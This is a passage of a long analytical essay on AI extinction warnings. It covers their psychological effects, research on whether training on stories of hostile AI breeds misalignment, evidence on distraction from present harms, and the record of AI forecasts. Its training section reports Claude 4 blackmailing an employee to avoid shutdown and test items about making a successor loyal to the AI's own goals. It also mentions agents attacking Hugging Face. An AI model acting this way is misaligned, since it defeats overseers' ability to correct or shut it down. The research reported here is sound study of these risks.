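None of this shows whether the warnings hurt people. No randomised study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured anxiety or hopelessness after people read or heard that AI might kill everyone. There is almost as little evidence on whether such a message makes people more or less willing to act, and it comes mainly from the message rankings. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment included a question about feelings towards AI, but the main article gives no result for it, and disliking AI is different from being anxious.

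Two other studies come close to testing whether such warnings cause anxiety, but they measured only beliefs. In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students each read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, including a sober account by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". None of the statements was about how they felt. With about 28 people per text, the study was also too small to detect anything but large effects.

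The other study took place at a public event at Harvard, where an audience heard a talk on AI and extinction followed by a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares answers from 89 people. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. The event had no control group, and people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are unlikely to be typical of the public. Still, the size of the change suggests that a long and serious presentation may have much more effect than five headlines. The survey did not cover whether people slept worse or cared less about present harms such as fraud afterwards.

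A study of distress would have to be large, because the case reports suggest that warnings may badly affect a few people and leave most unharmed. Suppose that in an ordinary month one person in 100 loses several nights' sleep to worry, and that a warning raises this to two in 100. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling. A smaller study that compared only average anxiety could easily miss it. Researchers would also have to question participants again some weeks later, since a brief fright is much less harmful than a lasting one.

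Deliberately frightening people raises ethical problems, but they are manageable. Researchers could take a warning already in the news, show a randomly chosen group of readers a version that ends with something useful they can do, and show the rest a version without it. Such a study would be more useful than another poll to anyone who wants to warn the public without causing needless distress.

### Training AI on stories about hostile AI

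Some people object to doom scenarios because of their effect on AI systems, which learn from them, rather than on the feelings of human readers. Readers have raised this objection with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. They fear that the group could help create misaligned AI by describing it in public.

The idea is reasonable given how developers build language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If the AIs in that text usually lie and resist being shut down, a model that then has to act as an AI assistant may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

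Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI:

- One learned from ordinary web text.
- One learned from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
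- One learned from ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs misbehave, making up about 1% of the total.
- One learned from ordinary text plus about the same amount of invented documents in which AIs behave well.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles only, so the questions drawn from textbooks tested whether any effect extended beyond those situations.

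| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The critics' best evidence is in the second row, where removing text about AI made the models choose better. But the filter removed news, safety research and science fiction together, so the result cannot show how much of the difference, if any, came from warnings about extinction. Adding documents about AI behaving badly had a modest effect that did not extend to the textbook questions. Random choice between the two options in each question would give 50%, so even the model given those documents had no real preference for the bad action. Documents about AI behaving well had by far the largest effect.

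Before releasing a pretrained model, companies teach it how to behave in post-training, partly by rewarding good answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text then made the bad choice 34% of the time, while the model trained with the good documents did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI now did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct.

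That result is only partly reassuring. Adding bad documents only near the end of pretraining could cause a lasting increase in bad choices. The researchers' summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that further training on harmless material partly undid the benefits of post-training, moving models back towards their earlier behaviour. The researchers trained each version only once because of the cost, and they tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

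In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI repeated the test on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither, then trained all three in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and programming. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more realistic conversations, the difference mostly vanished, and the copy trained on bad documents sometimes behaved better. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the three had similar average scores. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have used too few documents or added them too late, and that the documents may have helped the models recognise when they were being tested.

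Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about its own models. In one of its tests, Claude learns that an employee plans to shut it down and finds emails about the man's affair. Claude 4 often responded by blackmailing him. In May 2026, Anthropic publicly attributed this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

The supporting research is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude's safety training had hardly covered situations where it acts with tools. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. Consistent with this account, the model behaved worse when the AI in a similar test had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow,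 together with stories about admirable AIs, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. But this improvement does not prove that stories about bad AIs caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether a model trained without those stories would still blackmail anyone, and they mainly suspect science fiction rather than sober warnings. Their co-author Hubinger has both warned of extinction and worked on this possible side effect.

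*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which AI Futures Project wrote before these experiments, argues that post-training matters far more than pretraining and that any one scenario is a tiny fraction of the training text. The OpenAI results support the first point better than those of Tice and colleagues, who found that a large difference survived post-training. The second point is a strong argument against blaming a particular essay, but a weaker one against the worry that thousands of essays together have an effect.

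The group's best argument is that AI companies choose their models' training text, so if stories of hostile AI cause trouble, the companies can filter them out or add better ones, and nobody else has to stop discussing the danger. The 2026 experiments strengthen this argument because adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers deceiving people or seizing power and decides against it, so even the most effective remedy found so far involves training models on text about the danger.

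## What public records show about distraction

The headline experiments tested whether individual readers stop caring about present harms. The distraction claim also covers investors, legislatures, funders, conferences and newsrooms, whose behaviour leaves public records. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk affects investment, legislation, executives' influence on policy, and how companies frame the debate. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from the harm AI does today.

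The second premise assumes that one cause can gain attention and money only if another loses them. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this in general but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it may do nothing to prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI, so a team with one budget has to choose between the two goals.

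Some people who warn about extinction do rank it above present harms. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton said the same year that AI replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, takes a milder view. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that limited money is a reason to plan for them together. Public records can help show whether governments and funders have dealt with both, as Price hopes, or neglected present harms, as critics might fear from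 Tegmark's remark.

### Investment

The *Nature* editorial plausibly claims that talk of doomsday brings AI companies investment. An investor who believes AI could overthrow humanity must also believe it is powerful, and may want a share of it before a competitor gets one. Marcus adds that the money has concentrated power in a few companies, which he considers highly dangerous in itself.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that many warnings do not depend on AI being all-powerful. Research on how a language model might help someone make a biological weapon is poor advertising for the model. They also point out that extra investment need not take resources away from work on present harms, because some of it could fund that work.

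The events of September 2026 allow a rough check of Marcus's claim that venture capitalists put in billions more after each wave of warnings. Lennard suspects that the people who profit from the AI boom will also profit from investment in AI safety, but she acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. The fall counts against Marcus's claim but doesn't refute it, because share prices are not venture capital and many things move markets. The executives were also calling for slower development, which could reduce profits whatever investors believed about extinction. A better test would follow private funding rounds for several months after each wave of warnings.

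### Executives in the policy debate

Technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is the reason, since tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the risks. Wealth and existing influence are enough to explain the executives' prominence.

Many American states have set up committees to study AI and advise on policy. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks discussed in reports from 18 of these committees with those in academic papers on human–computer interaction and related fields.

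| Risk | Share of committee reports | Share of academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

Companies took part in the committees' work, but fear of an AI takeover is unlikely to be the reason, since none of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from academia and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google as well as government representatives.

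The reports did give present harms less space than they might have, but mainly because the committees were so interested in the benefits of AI. Fear seems to have played a smaller part. The researchers scored how deeply the reports engaged with each subject, giving AI in government services 83% for benefits and 58% for risks. No committee mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture.

Existential risk has had a larger place at international meetings than in state committees. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues find this focus natural, since a climate summit also concentrates on global warming rather than local air pollution. The comparison is only partly convincing, because biased or fraudulent uses of AI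 also cross borders, especially when a few companies supply much of the world.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues make a broader version of the complaint in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024). They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that empirical researchers have documented and the "abstract and mainly hypothetical issues" in some of the most influential international AI initiatives. This gap supports the critics' description of the agenda, but it doesn't show what would have filled the agenda if nobody had mentioned extinction. It might have been bias and surveillance, or it might have been economic growth, as in the state committees.

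### What companies put first

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer public discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If the allegation is right, OpenAI was trying to hide its dangers, which counts against the idea that it advertises them.

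The companies' own safety policies support the critics better. Many leading developers have published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the company's planned response if a model acquires one. Silva and Oduro note that these frameworks centre on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so a model that systematically disadvantaged Black people seeking housing or jobs would not activate their safeguards. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which refers "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. A company may handle bias under separate policies, but the choice of triggers still affects which tests its staff build and which problems can delay a release.

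Anthropic made a similar distinction in a draft federal law that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government therefore could not use this power to block a chatbot for giving dangerous advice to individual children.

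Congress could pass another law to protect those children. But the draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, and the states have written many of the American rules on present harms. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would be rewritten. If a final version cancelled state rules on chatbots or hiring in exchange for a federal rule on catastrophes, it would be a clear case of concern about catastrophes weakening protection from present harms.

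### Laws on present harms and on catastrophic risk

American legislators have not neglected present harms in favour of distant ones. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 state AI laws and 28 on data centres between January and the start of July, compared with 121 and 27 in the same period of 2025. Only a few of these laws concern catastrophic risk.

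| Subject | What US states did |
|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, which hold continuing, personal conversations | 14 laws in the first half of 2026, from more than 100 bills |
| Data centres | 28 laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Use of AI by health insurers | At least 6 laws in the first half of 2026 |
| The most powerful ("frontier") models | Laws in California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in 2026, and whistleblower protection in Connecticut |
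| Broad protection from discrimination by algorithms | Colorado greatly reduced the scope of its 2024 law |

The chatbot laws respond to harm that has occurred or that parents fear now. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that the laws commonly require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors and have a procedure for users in crisis. Both parties support them. Of the 14 laws in Brennen's count, eight come from Republican-controlled states and six from Democratic-controlled states.

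Laws on frontier models are fewer and mostly concern information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits. Three days after Coxon's resignation, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that U.S. senators still disagreed about how far a safety bill should go.

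In California, legislators' interest in catastrophic risk has grown while their interest in present harms has continued. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. California then enacted a law on frontier AI in 2025. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists a 2026 bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody, which no other state forbids. The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September.

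The extinction debate did not stop states from suing over present harms either. On 14 October 2026, five weeks after Coxon's posts, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Lawyers prepare such cases for months, so the timing does not rule out that the September warnings affected prosecutors' priorities.

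### The retreat on discrimination

The critics' best example from the law is algorithmic discrimination. Crawford, Gebru and Buolamwini had spent years trying to bring this harm to legislators' attention, but Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection from it in 2026. Colorado's law had been the main American attempt at such protection, and legislators scaled it back after two years of argument.

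Fear of extinction does not explain this well. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and the government threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects it would leave to the states. States then passed many new laws on both. Brennen thinks the order may have shaped what states chose to pass, though he says both subjects would probably have been popular anyway.

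The federal retreat has a similar history. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, and the Trump administration began dismantling it as a barrier to innovation, according to Migineishvili and colleagues. The administration has also consistently opposed state laws on frontier models. Most of the people who weakened the rules on discrimination were therefore not preoccupied with human extinction, and they also resisted rules on catastrophic risk.

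Critics could reply that talk of extinction made the retreat easier by drawing away journalists and campaigners who would have fought it. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence about those people. A general distraction from present harms also would not explain why the same legislatures acted on chatbots, which produced more laws than any other AI subject, while another present harm lost its main law.

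Europe also pulled back. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, European Union negotiators agreed to modify and simplify parts of the AI Act shortly before most of it was due to take effect. Businesses often ask for simpler rules, and it would be hard to trace this change to fear of a superintelligence.

### Research

The clearest evidence of a shift comes from research conferences. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harm AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

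| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, after growing fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580. The number of ethics papers also nearly quadrupled over the whole period, and their share of all papers was slightly higher at the end than at the start. Safety's larger share therefore came from the rest of the field rather than from ethics. At the seven mainstream conferences on machine learning and language, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%.

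Much of this safety research has little to do with extinction. Silva and Oduro found that 72% of it dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks that test a model's defences, or training methods that make models behave as intended. This work can also help with present problems. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI or methods for controlling untrustworthy AI. That is an undercount, because some of this research is published outside the conferences, such as on company websites. Even so, treating all growth in "safety" research as growth in doom research would greatly overstate the growth in doom research.

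Silva and Oduro have a stronger complaint about what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The gap is partly due to definitions, since the classifier put most papers on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer a second measure that avoids it. Among the 254 papers from both fields that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The pattern held even for papers showing that safety measures caused the harm, as when a filter for toxic language works badly for speakers of African American English.

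This is good evidence that the two fields define harm differently, which matters if companies and governments consult only one of them. It is weaker evidence that the growth of safety research took anything away, because papers focused on race made up 5–7% of ethics research every year, both before and after safety research began growing quickly.

### Grants and searches

Funding is harder to trace. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a check published in late 2023 by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who warn of catastrophe than to their critics. Grunewald looked for data on whether attention was zero-sum, while critics and defenders were mostly just asserting that it was or wasn't.

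In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period. After the spring of 2023, Google searches for critics such as Gebru and for organisations like hers were mostly at least as common as before, and several critics gained Twitter followers faster.

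The one exception was copyright. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell slightly, after adjusting for interest in AI as a whole. Grunewald regarded each piece of evidence as weak on its own, and acknowledged that foundations can take months to change course. The check makes it unlikely that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed in 2023, but it covered less than a year and cannot show what happened over the next three years.

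Marcus thinks the "Doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars by now, perhaps more. That would be about five times the foundations' 2023 pledge, but his figure is a rough guess about several years of fundraising, so the ratio means little. A useful comparison would cover grants to both fields for each year up to 2026 and separate philanthropy from what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. It would also need a rule for classifying work that serves both fields, such as outside audits of AI models.

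### News coverage

One topic is more likely to crowd out others in the news than in law because a front page has limited room. Ball and Lennard both wrote about a news cycle in which a few posts on X had crowded out almost all other coverage of AI.

Journalists have given present harms a good deal of coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks in news articles with those in academic papers and found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible harms to society. Misinformation was the seventh most common risk category in the academic papers but was more prominent in the news. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found rising coverage of AI incidents involving faked media, child safety, cyberattacks, fraud and jobs.

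The press was also reporting worry about losing control of AI before the current AI companies existed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage. They found growing concern about loss of control, along with growing hope for uses such as healthcare.

None of these studies covers September 2026. The natural test is to count stories about fraud, bias, chatbots and surveillance in the weeks before and after 8 September. If those stories became rarer while coverage of extinction rose sharply, the critics would have evidence of at least a temporary distraction. If their number held steady, the extra stories about extinction must have replaced something other than present harms. The count should run for several months, because a lasting loss of interest would matter much more to a campaign against biased hiring software than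 a two-week interruption.

### Why two rising trends settle little

Defenders of the warnings often point out that attention to present harms has risen along with attention to extinction, which is true of ethics papers, chatbot laws and the grants of 2023. This refutes the claim that attention to extinction has entirely replaced attention to present harms, but present harms might have received even more attention without the warnings.

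The conference figures cannot show whether alarm about AI and the boom in safety research reduced or increased work on ethics, because nobody can observe how many ethics papers would have been published without them. Researchers published 1,213 in 2025. If they would otherwise have published 1,500, because some of the students who chose safety would have worked on bias instead, then safety displaced nearly 300 papers. If they would have published only 1,000, because the alarm made AI's effects on society a more attractive subject, then it added more than 200.

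ChatGPT gave people new reasons to worry about extinction and about cheating, fraud and jobs, so both kinds of worry would have risen after 2022 even if neither affected the other. Critics also have to rule out other causes when the trends diverge. Protection from discrimination shrank in 2026 while concern about extinction grew, but federal pressure on the states is a simpler explanation for the lost protection than distraction.

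Two kinds of evidence would better test whether the warnings distract from present harms. One comes from cases where time or money is fixed, such as a conference agenda, a committee's hearing time or a foundation's annual budget. The round tables at the 2023 summit are a small example that supports the critics, because a fourth session on existential risk would have left none for rights and fairness. The other compares similar places with different exposure to the warnings. If states that took up frontier bills then passed fewer laws on present harms than similar states that did not, that would suggest displacement.

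In Brennen's account, California and New York passed the first two state laws on frontier models in 2025. They also passed companion chatbot laws that year, before any other state he counted. Concern about catastrophe evidently did not prevent them from acting on a present harm. But both states tend to regulate technology more than most, so the comparison cannot show that one concern encouraged the other.

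### Whether the companies mean it

The distraction claim reflects a suspicion that companies spread alarm because it is profitable. The evidence from inside the companies is against this. Coxon wrote that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt", and Hubinger supported this. Marcus accepts that at least some people at the companies are sincere, and finds it terrifying that they keep building the technology anyway.

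Ball also accepts that tech leaders may be sincere, but thinks their sincerity is part of the problem. He argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of super-smart men who create technology nobody else can understand, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it, and that journalists then treat them as the only experts. Insiders' assurances that they mean what they say therefore address the charge of cynicism but not Ball's criticism, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that flatter them.

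Lobbying is better evidence of a company's priorities than how sincere it sounds, because the company can lose something by lobbying. A company that feared a catastrophe should support binding rules to prevent one, including rules that slow its own work. The record is mixed. OpenAI opposed several state bills on frontier models but endorsed the one in Illinois, which requires audits from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI described this as reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. A single standard is also convenient for a large company, so the endorsement is consistent with both concern about catastrophe and self-interest.

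Anthropic's draft bill is a harder case because the company has built its reputation on safety. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment if they found an imminent danger. According to Bot Mutiny, AI companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic appeared to have put its business interests ahead of safety.

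Anthropic replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" that it had been recommending to federal and state lawmakers since June. That reply addresses the suggestion of secrecy better than the complaint that the draft was weak. A company might also prefer a modest bill if a stronger one could not pass, although Hashim feared that a modest law would prevent stronger ones later.

The people angriest about the draft were campaigners who fear a catastrophe, some of whom Stanciuc describes as "viscerally angry". Their anger complicates the idea that talk of extinction serves the companies at the expense of people harmed today. A company can warn of catastrophe and still ask for a weak law against it, in which case both the campaigners and the people harmed today lose. Researchers on bias and campaigners against extinction would then both benefit from independent evaluators and from states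 keeping their power to legislate.

Price sensibly suggests that decision-makers ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of a danger unless the motive affects the credibility of their advice. An AI company that says its product may be dangerous invites regulation, and in September 2026 such a statement coincided with falling share prices. Commercial interest is therefore not an obvious reason to discount the warning. It could, however, affect the company's advice on how strictly the law should treat the product, so legislators should also get that advice from someone else.

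## Forecasts and the charge that the alarm is premature

Critics who call the alarm about AI premature may mean that the dangerous technology is still far off, or that it is too early to do anything useful about it. Either can be true without the other. A danger 40 years away needs work today if the remedy takes 50 years, and people may be unable to do anything useful about a danger five years away if nobody understands it yet.

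Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, combining a forecast with the charge that the alarm is premature. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he also said that robots would take people's jobs.

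### How the dismissals have fared

Nobody can score Ng's timescale yet, but it now looks far too long. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Machines did learn less efficiently than people, but AI advanced quickly anyway. Ng also saw no way for the software of 2015 to turn evil, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't need to be evil to do so.

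In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, sent 193 fellows of the main American AI society Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that none of the 80 who replied chose the next 10 years, while 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. No superintelligence had appeared by March 2026, as all 80 had predicted.

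Etzioni's conclusion was the weak point. His article said that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, although he had asked them only about timing. He also treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". The dates in Etzioni's survey were also close to those in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. The two sides therefore largely agreed about timing but disagreed about whether a distant danger deserved attention.

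Claims about what language models could never do are easier to check. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday things that require common sense and planning. Language models now complete software tasks that take people hours and require a good deal of planning. LeCun could answer that software, unlike the physical world, consists of neat symbols, so success at programming doesn't show that language models can handle everyday life.

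Marcus made more specific forecasts in June 2022, when he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and Wadhwa (2022) joined him in offering to bet on them. AI would not be able to follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, or turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The Next Web (2022) printed the list in his own words. These predictions cannot be confirmed until 2029, although they could be proved wrong sooner.

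The claim about proofs has fared worst. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The claim about code looks doubtful but may still hold because it includes the word "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on some software projects that would take a person years, but that the projects it can complete with 90% reliability will be nearer to hours or days of human work. The claim about cooking depends on robots, so progress in language models is only weak evidence about it.

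Forecasters who gave probabilities also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The same forecasters overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

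### How the early dates have fared

Ball argues that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong, and some clear failures support him. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts checked against events, grades that statement as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the same date AI would prove theorems as competently as he could, and he was also wrong.

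Another forecaster in the collection, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar reward. That forecast failed, but one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026. AI therefore missed McLau's deadline by less than a year, which a count of failed predictions would not show.

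Longer scenarios can be checked in more detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project compares its own scenario with what happened. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and computing power grew mostly on schedule. But OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had assumed. The group graded itself, which is a reason for caution, though it did publish its misses.

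Many warnings had no date. Dafoe and Russell note that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky all pointed to the danger without saying it was imminent, and that Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Critics cannot count such warnings as failed predictions, but the warnings also get no credit for being early, because nothing that happened by any particular year could have counted against them.

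### What forecasters expect now

The most detailed recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy researchers. The institute compares their answers with those of about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined this as a publicly sold system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80%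 chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

Those dates are conditional, so they make AGI sound somewhat closer than the experts think it is. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

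Other forecasters expect it much sooner. A two-year review of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* lists several timelines, including one from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts. In February 2026 its users put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The forecasts differ in their definitions and in who chooses to take part. Still, neither Metaculus nor LEAP supports a timescale of centuries.

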